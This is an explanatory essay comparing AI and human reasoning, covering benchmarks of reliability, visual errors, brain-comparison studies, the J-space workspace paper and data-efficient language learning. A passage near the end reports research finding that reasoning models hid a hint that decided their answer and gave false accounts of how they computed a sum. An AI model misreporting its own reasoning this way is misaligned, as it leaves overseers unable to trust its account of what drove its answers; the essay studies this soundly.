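The reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved the puzzle with a few disks but almost never with ten. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. They did no better when the researchers gave them the solution method. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes the Apple team's term for the result, "complete accuracy collapse".

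A small error rate would produce a collapse like this even in a solver who knew the method perfectly. The table assumes that each move has a 99.5% chance of being right and takes ten tokens to write down.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 97% | 70 |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 10,230 |
| 13 | 8,191 | Practically zero | 81,910 |

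The failure at ten disks is therefore good evidence that the models are less reliable over long tasks, but weak evidence that they did not understand the puzzle. Giving them the method didn't help, which also suggests that understanding was not the problem, since a solver who already knows the method gains nothing from being told it.

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with the help of an AI model that he listed as a co-author. It made three objections. First, models have a limit on how much they can write, and some had stopped listing moves because the list was getting too long. Second, models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Third, some of the Apple team's other puzzles had no solution, because they required six or more pairs of people to cross a river in a boat that holds three, under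 rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple team had counted it as a failure when models didn't solve these.

Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, and only some of its objections explain the results. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so by the estimate in the table, the limit would stop them at 13 disks but not at ten. Models also failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. The objection about the program is more serious. A person who had to produce 1,023 moves without a mistake would probably write a program too, and that wouldn't be evidence that she couldn't think.

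Later in 2025, a team from Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave a small language model the current position, asked it for one move at a time, and took a vote among repeated answers to catch mistakes. The instructions also contained the strategy, so the model did not have to find a plan. But the experiment shows that suitable software around a model can remove the limit on how long a solution it can carry out.

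Quanta Magazine recounts that reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad soon after the Apple paper appeared. A proof of a few pages requires far more ingenuity than the paper's disk-moving puzzle, but it has far fewer steps where a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

### Easy questions, sixteen attempts

All the models in the two Apple studies are now out of date. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that tests current models on questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one prompt, the model must say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another,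 it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark includes images in 316 prompts, and Google keeps 432 of the 544 private.

The researchers began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. A question qualified as a seed only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. The scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions in general, because the researchers discarded questions that all five models answered correctly every time.

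Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single attempt, or at least once in several. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often it is right on every attempt. In Humanity's First Exam, a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers all four correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers. Shunyu Yao and colleagues had introduced this kind of score in 2024 for AI customer-service agents. They found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks eight times out of eight.

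Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and solved every family at least once, but they passed the 16-answer test on an average of 85.8% of families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for individual models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, getting 97.8% of single attempts right and passing the test on 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed on 80.5% of families. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Intelligence Index, passed on 73.7%, and the weakest model passed on 18.6%.

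These results are better than you would expect from the single-attempt scores. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 16 right answers in a row is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. At 96%, it is 52%. The top five models achieved between 80.5% and 92.4%, so their errors must cluster on particular prompts.

Astra's errors are strongly clustered. It made 16 attempts at each of 136 families, or 2,176 answers in total, and at its average error rate about 48 of those would be wrong. If the errors were independent, about 41 families would contain at least one. Only about ten did, with an average of four or five wrong answers each.

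Errors that cluster in one kind of task affect work differently from scattered ones. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most jobs with many steps. This is true if its errors are independent. But if most of them come from counting objects in pictures, the model will do far better than expected on a job with no pictures and far worse on one that involves counting stock from photos. An employer would then do better to find out which steps the model is bad at than to rely on its average accuracy.

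Running the model several times and keeping the most common answer also works less well when errors cluster on particular questions. Voting removes an error the model makes once in ten attempts, but if the model gives the same wrong answer to a question three times out of four, voting will usually select that answer.

### How people did on the same questions

Google's researchers did some limited testing of people. According to Faisal, at least three of four independent raters answered every seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, but the comparison is rough because the raters' figure covers only the seeds, while Astra's also covers the variations.

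The raters' 90.8% can't be compared with the models' 16-answer scores. A person who answers correctly 90.8% of the time would have a 21% chance of getting all 16 answers right if her errors were independent. Human errors probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but it could be well above or well below Astra's 92.4%. The benchmark shows that frontier models sometimes fail at easy things, but not that people fail less often.

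Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims "significant progress" by frontier models over the previous six months but gives no figures. The researchers selected questions in a way that put the five older models at a disadvantage, which would exaggerate any increase in scores. A newer model with different weak spots would score higher on these questions even if it were no more reliable overall. To keep the test difficult, Google is offering $50,000 in prizes to members of the public who find additional easy questions that current models get wrong.

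### Trouble with seeing

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the remaining wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam to misread images. Mistakes about position, direction or the path of a line account for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so the error rate was at least about twice as high for prompts with an image as for those without.

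Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts. A model that has registered five mugs when there are six can still be wrong about which ones are steaming, however long it reasons. People who lose count get round this by looking again, perhaps pointing at each mug in turn, and each look gives them new information.

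A larger study of images found the same weakness in scientific and written symbols. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, gave leading models more than 13,000 questions about handwritten Chinese characters, emoji, graphs, circuit diagrams and chemical structures. At the easiest level, the models only had to recognise symbols. At the next, they had to combine several symbols and reason about them, and at the hardest, they had to do things like correct errors and check whether the symbols made sense together. The models often did worse at recognising symbols than at the supposedly harder tasks.

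In mathematics, for example, models misidentified the type of function in a graph but gave a good explanation by recalling the general properties of logarithms or quadratics. In physics, they could recite Ohm's law but misread which quantity the graph plotted. When Li and colleagues showed models handwritten characters with a wrong stroke, the models tended to read each one as the nearest real character and so missed the error they were supposed to find.

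Li and colleagues conclude that models often make up for poor visual perception with knowledge of language and familiar types of problem. This is plausible, but the levels differ in more than difficulty, because a reasoning question usually contains more text and so reveals more of what is in the picture. Human readers make a similar mistake when they overlook a misspelling because they know what the word should be. A proofreader can learn to look at the letters one by one, which the models could not do reliably.

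The result also affects how to interpret tests of reasoning. If a model answers a question about a graph correctly without reading the graph properly, its success depends on the graph being typical. An examiner could check for this by substituting an unusual graph and keeping the question the same.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Arseny Moskvichev, Melanie Mitchell and a colleague designed ConceptARC, published in 2023, to detect this kind of success. Its 160 tasks are grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, but simpler. They fall into 16 groups, each based on one idea, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A solver who has grasped the idea should be able to solve every task in the group.

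In 2025, Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked people and reasoning models to solve grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the grids were given as text, the models at their best were about as accurate as people, but the rules they stated relied more often than people's on surface shortcuts, such as the numbers that stood for colours. When the grids were given as pictures, the models were much less accurate, yet many of the rules they stated were the intended ones. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability on the text version and understated it on the picture version. This conclusion assumes that the stated rule was the one actually used, which is uncertain for models and sometimes for people.

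A newer version of the test detects shortcuts without asking for explanations. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles from three parts: an arrangement of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action to perform on the selection. One puzzle has a hollow yellow rectangle with red squares around and inside it, and the rule is to turn the squares inside the rectangle green. Changing "inside" to "above" produces a different puzzle with the same objects. They used the program to make ConceptARC-100, a collection of 1,600 tasks, 100 for each idea, and checked them all by hand.

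Each task shows three worked examples and then gives ten new grids to solve, up from three in the original test. Ten grids are much more likely than three to expose a wrong rule. Suppose the correct rule is to turn only the small squares inside the rectangle green, but a model concludes from the examples that it should turn every small square green. Its answer will be right when all the small squares are inside the rectangle and wrong if any are outside.

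The best language model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the individual grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%, so in 70% of tasks it got some grids right and others wrong under the same rule. Its errors clustered, like those in Humanity's First Exam. If they had been independent, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of tasks.

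The 23% probably understates how often the model found the right rule. An answer counts as wrong if a single cell is wrong, so a model that understands the rule can still fail by miscopying one of several hundred cells. Faulty tasks are a less likely explanation for the failures. For 69% of tasks, at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids, which would be very unlikely if the examples did not determine the rule.

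The models did best on ideas that depend on position. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of grids right for "centre" and 73% for "above and below", but only 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". The low score for counting may partly reflect how the new puzzles display the result, as coloured stripes drawn over the grid. But the models received the grids as text, so poor visual perception can't be the only reason they have trouble counting.

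Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models so that others could repeat their work. Closed frontier models do far better than open ones on other grid puzzles, so 23% is not a reliable estimate for Astra or Fable 5.2. Open models have also improved quickly. Qwen3-32B, an older and slightly larger model from the same company, solved only 10.5% of the grids.

The eight language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC tasks and 31% on the new ones. The models may have seen the original tasks in training, because those tasks have been public since 2023, or the new tasks may be harder. Mondorf and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. No people tried the new tasks for comparison.

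The researchers also trained a much smaller network, with about 18 million parameters, only on the worked examples of these puzzles. With three examples per task, it got 18% of the grids right and solved 2% of tasks completely. With 24 examples per task, it got 77% of the grids right and solved 58% of tasks completely, more than any of the language models did with three. This suggests that the small network had been learning partial rules because three examples were too few to rule them out. The language models never received the extra examples, so it is unknown whether the same is true of them.

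### What the models had grouped together

If a model had grasped an idea such as "inside", we might expect it to process all the "inside" puzzles in a similar way. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by recording the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the three examples. They treated each recording as a point in space and measured how often two puzzles that shared a feature were closer together than two that did not. Chance would give 50%.

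Puzzles that required the same action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, were closer together 73% of the time at the point in the network where the effect was strongest. The figure was 64.5% for puzzles based on the same idea and 58% for puzzles that required selecting objects in the same way. Because grids with the same action might simply look alike, the researchers then compared only puzzles that looked alike. The figure for actions fell only slightly, to 71.6%.

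The model had therefore picked up something more abstract than the look of the grids, which counts against the view that it only matches surface patterns. But it grouped the puzzles mainly by what to do, and much less clearly by which objects to do it to. This would fit with a model that gets some grids right and others wrong, because turning the wrong squares green is a mistake about which objects to change. The evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change the internal activity to see whether the answers changed too. The model may not use this grouping at all when it solves a puzzle.

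### Whether people are any more consistent

People also give different answers to problems that have the same logic. The best-known demonstration is a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Few people get it right, and many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

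In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students the same problem as a rule about drinking. Each of the four cards stood for a person in a bar and showed either their drink or their age. About three-quarters of the students correctly chose to check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old. Almost none solved the version with letters and numbers. Changing the subject matter therefore affected these students more than changing the numbers affected GPT-4o.

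It would be absurd to conclude that the students couldn't reason, and the same standard should apply to machines. A model that fails on an altered problem may still have reasoned when it solved the original. The failure shows that its earlier success depended partly on something other than the logic, which is true of people as well. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) goes further, proposing that people and language models share some of the mechanisms behind everyday reasoning.

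To tell whether human errors are slips or stable mistakes, researchers have to ask people again, which few comparisons with AI do. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* did this with 49 participants. Later in the session, it repeated each question that a participant had got wrong and asked for a short justification of the second answer. Someone who was guessing would often change her answer, while someone with a mistaken belief would tend to give the same answer again and defend it.

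Pointing out that people are inconsistent too is less helpful to an employer deciding whether to trust a system. Colleagues eventually learn roughly where a person goes wrong, and people share many weaknesses, such as tiredness and boredom. A model's weaknesses are harder to guess from its strengths. For example, few people would expect a system that can write a research-level proof to miscount mugs.

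People can also be more careful when it matters. A nurse counting tablets may occasionally be wrong, but if the dose is dangerous she will count again, and a colleague may check her. Models can do something similar with text, where longer reasoning reduces their errors. Longer reasoning helps far less with pictures, so human inconsistency is the weakest excuse for models' errors there.

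## What happens inside the models, compared with the brain

People are fairly good at predicting one another's mistakes because they make similar ones. A teacher who has forgotten to carry the one expects a tired pupil to do the same. If a language model reached its answers in much the same way as a person, this experience would also help people predict when the model will fail. Researchers compare activity inside a model with activity inside a brain during the same task to find out whether the two work in similar ways.

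### Methods of comparison

A language model has dozens of layers. Each one turns the text so far into vectors (long lists of numbers), and researchers can record all of them. The layers contain attention heads, small components that each select earlier words and pass on information from them. A large model has several thousand heads. Brains are much harder to record. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons. Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons, but only a tiny fraction of them.

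One way to compare a model with a brain is to test how well the model's internal activity predicts the brain's. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used recordings from two macaque monkeys that had looked at 22,248 photographs of objects. The electrodes were in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The researchers gave the same photographs to 162 vision models and fitted an equation that predicts each neuron's response from a model's internal activity. They then tested the equation on photographs left out of the fitting. No model could predict the responses perfectly, because a neuron does not respond exactly the same way twice. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) had already reported that networks of this kind predicted neurons in this region better than any previous model.

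Successful prediction shows that the model and the brain contain some of the same information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a barometer may predict whether people will take umbrellas, but removing it won't change whether they do. To find out whether particular parts of a model matter, researchers switch them off, usually by setting their output to zero, and measure how far accuracy falls. Because almost any damage does some harm, they compare this with the fall in accuracy when they switch off the same number of parts at random.

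### Brain-like heads that did little of the work

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, combined the two methods. They used EEG recordings from people completing sequences of icons, each following one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the missing eighth item is B. The experiment recruited 25 adults, five of whom dropped out before the last session. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025), the original report on those recordings, found that some model layers resembled the brain activity and suggested removing attention heads as a next step.

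In the new study, 17 open-weight models completed the same patterns with words or symbols in place of icons. Pinier and colleagues gave every attention head three scores. The brain score measured whether patterns that produced similar activity in the head also produced similar activity at the front of people's brains. The eight patterns form 28 pairs, so each score is based on 28 comparisons. The concept score was high if a head responded to the pattern itself, whether the items were English words, German words or symbols.

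The third score measured a head's effect on the answer. The researchers scrambled a prompt so that the model could no longer find the pattern, then copied in one head's output from an intact prompt. If the right answer became much more probable, that head was evidently important. Researchers call the highest-scoring heads function-vector heads.

A head's brain score had almost no relation to its effect on the answer. The average correlation across the 17 models was 0.017, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers then removed heads in order, ranked by each score and by two attention patterns they had noticed in the most brain-like heads. The table shows the largest average loss of accuracy beyond what random removal caused.

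| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss (percentage points) | Share of all heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest effect on the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Clearest response to the pattern itself | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Most similar to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Most attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Most attention to the odd one out | 0.3 or less | Any |

The top row is partly a result of how the researchers chose those heads. They selected them for their effect on the answer, so removing them was bound to do a lot of damage. Random removal is a fairer comparison, and it shows that the brain-like heads did contribute, since removing them did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models.

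Some attention heads attended mainly to the odd one out, such as the lone B in AAABAAA, and eye-tracking showed that people looked there too. The match with human gaze held in all 17 models. Strangely, removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B, about a sixth of all its heads, reduced accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. In five of the eight patterns the odd one out is also the answer, so it is impossible to tell whether people looked at it because it was unusual or because it was right.

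These results count against treating resemblance to brain activity as proof of shared reasoning, but the measurement was rough. EEG recorded while people look at a screen reflects eye movements and attention as well as reasoning, and errors in 28 comparisons could hide a real relation. Removing an attention head from a model may also do little harm because other heads do the same job. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and all the models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

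### Prediction in the other direction

In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto reported a different problem with brain comparisons. Researchers had usually measured how well a model predicts the activity of neurons. Muzellec and Kar also measured how well neurons predict the activity of the model, which they call reverse predictivity. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. According to Libero's *L'intelligenza artificiale non "ragiona" come il cervello umano*, the macaques viewed 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic scenes of ten subjects, such as bears, cars and faces, and another 300 images in styles such as line drawings.

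The models' activity predicted the neurons' activity much better than the reverse. This imbalance disappeared when the researchers used one animal's neurons to predict another's. A simple explanation is that the models respond to everything the neurons respond to, and to many other things. For example, a model might detect shape, colour and the fine texture of the background, while the neurons respond only to shape and colour. The model would then predict the neurons perfectly, but the neurons would not predict the model's responses to texture. If the model relies on that texture to recognise bears, it may fail to recognise one against an unusual background when a monkey would succeed.

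The experiment compared vision models that recognise objects with neurons in monkeys, so Libero's headline that AI does not "reason" like the human brain goes well beyond it. The finding may help explain why models misread pictures that people find easy, but it does not show how a language model works through a proof. The study also found that the parts of the models that could be predicted from the neurons' activity were better at predicting human behaviour, which makes them the useful parts to examine when trying to anticipate human-like mistakes.

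### Switching rules after one error

Other studies have found structure that models and people seem to share. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and models saw nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" and answered "left" or "right" to each. A right answer earned $5 or $25, and a wrong one earned nothing. From time to time, without warning, all the right answers reversed. Someone who had noticed that the answers always reversed together would need only one mistake, on "baf" for example, to know that she should also change her answer to "teq". Someone who had memorised the words separately would have to relearn each one.

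In some sessions, both people and models switched after one error. In those sessions, people got the next answer right more than 90% of the time and models about 80%. These figures are high partly by definition, because Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference only if the answers after the first error were better than chance. Models had significantly fewer such sessions than people, which is more informative. Larger open-weight models had more of them than smaller ones. The best commercial models in the study, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

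The researchers also treated each vector of the open-weight models' internal activity as a point in space and examined how the points were arranged. When a model had inferred the switch, changing from one set of rules to the other moved the points in roughly the same direction, whatever the word or answer. A program trained to tell the two sets of rules apart in some conditions could therefore tell them apart in others. This pattern was weaker in the sessions without inference. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern in neurons of the human hippocampus, a region important for memory, when people made this kind of inference. Zeng and Wang compared their results with those published recordings and did not record brain activity themselves.

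There is also evidence that the structure behind this resemblance helps with inference. When the researchers trained the upper layers of models towards this arrangement, the share of sessions in which the models showed inference rose 2.7-fold.

### Symbols inside vectors

Psychologists and linguists have long described thought as manipulating symbols, where the position of each symbol matters. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but mean different things. The early AI programs that Dreyfus criticised had symbols because engineers wrote them in. A neural network has only vectors, and simply adding the word vectors would give both sentences the same total.

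In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way round this, called a tensor product representation. Each word gets a vector, each role in the sentence gets another, and multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives a grid. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the grids add up as follows:

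| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The first column holds the subject and the second the object, so the two sentences now differ. In real networks the vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and another transformation mixes the columns, so nobody can see the structure just by looking at the numbers.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models develop such a scheme without anyone building it in. The Yale-led team fitted Smolensky's equation to the internal vectors of seven language models. When they replaced a model's own vectors with the ones from the equation, its behaviour hardly changed. They studied GPT-OSS-20b in most detail, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

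An equation with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything, so a good fit alone would prove little. Two further tests are more convincing. In the first, the researchers fitted the equation only to sentences in which "scientist" had roles other than subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. In the second, they gave a model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" to the lawyer's role in the model's vectors. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

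This is good evidence against the idea that language models only keep track of which words tend to occur together. It is weaker evidence of a similarity to the brain, because McCoy and colleagues compared the models with a theory of human thought, not with brain recordings. Researchers don't yet know how the brain keeps track of who chased whom. Other mathematical schemes can also combine words with roles, and Smolensky's equation may only approximate what the models do.

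### A workspace for unspoken thoughts

The most ambitious comparison with human thinking is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. It starts from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes we are not aware of, such as keeping our balance. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it at once. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

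Anthropic's researchers looked for information that a model could put into words. For every token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing that token, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to find a direction in the activity that generally stands for that token. These directions make up the J-space, named after the Jacobian, the mathematical tool the researchers used. The J-space accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

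In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions that each required one unstated step. The answer changed to match the new step 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

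Routine processing did not depend on the J-space in this way. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, it called the language French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Suppressing the most active J-space directions left the model able to classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with unspoken steps fell almost to zero under the strongest suppression.

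The division between flexible and automatic processing looks like the one in the theory. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) calls the finding a landmark. The two neuroscientists developed the brain version of the theory and have an obvious interest in it applying more widely, but they also point to large differences. Brain activity circulates in loops and continues without any input, whereas a language model's activity passes through its layers once for each token. The text it writes can partly substitute for the loops. A conversation also leaves no lasting trace in the model's connections. The J-space held about 25 active tokens at a time, but many were aspects of the same idea, so it held around six separate ideas. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory.

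Anthropic published other invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are much less likely to be peculiar to Claude. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but took no position on whether it resembles the brain's workspace. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, writing for the research organisation Eleos AI, accept that some information in the model has a privileged role. They doubt the paper has shown that this information forms a single stream, as the theory requires, because the items might become available through many unrelated mechanisms.

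On a functionalist view, anything that does the same job as the brain's workspace is also a workspace, whatever it is made of. Whether it comes with conscious experience is a separate dispute.

### Whether the written working is the real working

The spider example also shows that a model can take a reasoning step without writing it down. This matters for reasoning models because their chain of thought seems like an easy way to find out how they reached an answer. A chain of thought is called faithful if it describes what led to the answer.

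In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's chain of thought includes what influenced its answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had clearly used the hint, so a faithful chain of thought should have included it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the test covers only one kind of omission, but it shows that a plausible chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer.

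The explanations a model gives afterwards can also be wrong. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

People also give false accounts of their reasons. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Dehaene and Naccache say that people can observe their own thinking mainly when it is slow and goes one step at a time. For example, people can report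 the steps they took in long division but not how they recognised their mother.

Something similar may hold for models. With the J-space suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The model was evidently using the written steps to reach its answers, since they made up for a damaged internal memory. A chain of thought is therefore most informative when the problem is too hard to solve without it. When a model could have answered immediately, its working may be only an account written alongside the answer. Even on a hard problem, a chain of thought can include the necessary steps but omit an influence on the answer, such as the professor's opinion.

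### How a process gap bears on capability

None of these studies found a task that models cannot do because they work differently from a brain. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, completed 82% of the sequences in the EEG study, although how closely its attention heads matched brain activity had little to do with how important they were. Differences in how models and brains work are poor evidence that models are less capable, and testing a capability directly is usually easier.

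Internal evidence is more useful for predicting where a model will be unreliable, which often doesn't require a comparison with the brain. In the experiment with nonsense words, the important difference was between sessions of the same kind of model. The model could switch after one error when its activity kept the rules separate from the words; otherwise, it had to relearn the answers slowly. The model that Mondorf and colleagues examined on ConceptARC-100 grouped puzzles more clearly by what to do than by which objects to do it to, which suggests testing it on puzzles where choosing the objects is the hard part. The J-space results suggest that a model will be least dependable when it has to take several steps without writing anything down.

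The best models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are closed, so researchers outside the companies can test what they do but cannot record their internal activity or remove parts of them. Most evidence about internal processes comes from open-weight models or older versions of Claude, and nobody knows how much of it still applies to the models people now use.

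## How much experience, memory and energy each needs to learn

Language is a good skill for measuring the gap in learning efficiency between people and AI systems, because nearly every child learns a language and researchers know roughly how many words children hear.

### The words a child hears

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train language models on about as much text as a child hears. Its first report, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, says that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Its example is Chinchilla, a 2022 model that Google DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The report treats these tokens as words, and counts more than 10,000 of them for every word a 13-year-old has heard. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and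 Fraser, 2026) puts 10 million English words at about 13 million tokens. At that rate, Chinchilla was trained on about 1.1 trillion words, and the ratio is about 11,000 to one.

More recent models use far more text. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open-weight model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 28 trillion words, or 280,000 for every word the child hears. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 210,000 years to read it all. The conversion from tokens to words is rough because the text covers 119 languages and dialects.

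### Models trained on child-sized text

A model might be able to learn a language from much less text than this. Entrants in the BabyLM competition train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Since 2025, the rules have also limited each model to about ten passes through its text.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best models scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined judgements score 96%.

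The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that can swim is barking" into a question, an English speaker moves "is", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would give "Can the dog that swim is barking?" Most questions that children hear fit both rules, yet children learn the right one. In the experiments that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, small models did barely better than chance at forming questions, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help. Children handle syntax about as well as adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

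The 2026 results show no clear advance in grammar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score posted in that year's competition at the time of writing was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. The earlier score of 86% was higher, but it came from the 2024 competition, which did not limit how often a model could reread its text.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word category on 8 September. The entries scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP. On questions about everyday physical actions, such as what one can do with an object, they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing would score 37.5%. Yang and colleagues' own entry led by less than half a point. An AI system had planned and run their experiments.

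Extra text seems to matter more for some skills than for others. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on far more text. But they did worse than both Llama and people on tests of language understanding. In Wilcox (2025), the competition's organisers conclude that a child-sized amount of text can teach a model robust grammar, though not yet by a method that resembles a child's.

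### What the word count leaves out

A count of words leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a child's brain. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children could not work out grammar from the speech around them unless they were born with limits on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results leave open whether he was right. Small models without such limits have failed to learn the rarer constructions, but a better model might succeed.

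Evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, no matter how long it took. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, or two bits, which makes about 775 megabytes. The largest version of Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each, some 600 times as much. The genome also has to encode how to build the rest of the body, and it is too small to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. But 775 megabytes is ample for encoding a good learning method, including which brain regions connect and what a baby pays attention to. If evolution explains why children need so few words, it is probably because it gave them a better way of learning rather than a store of facts.

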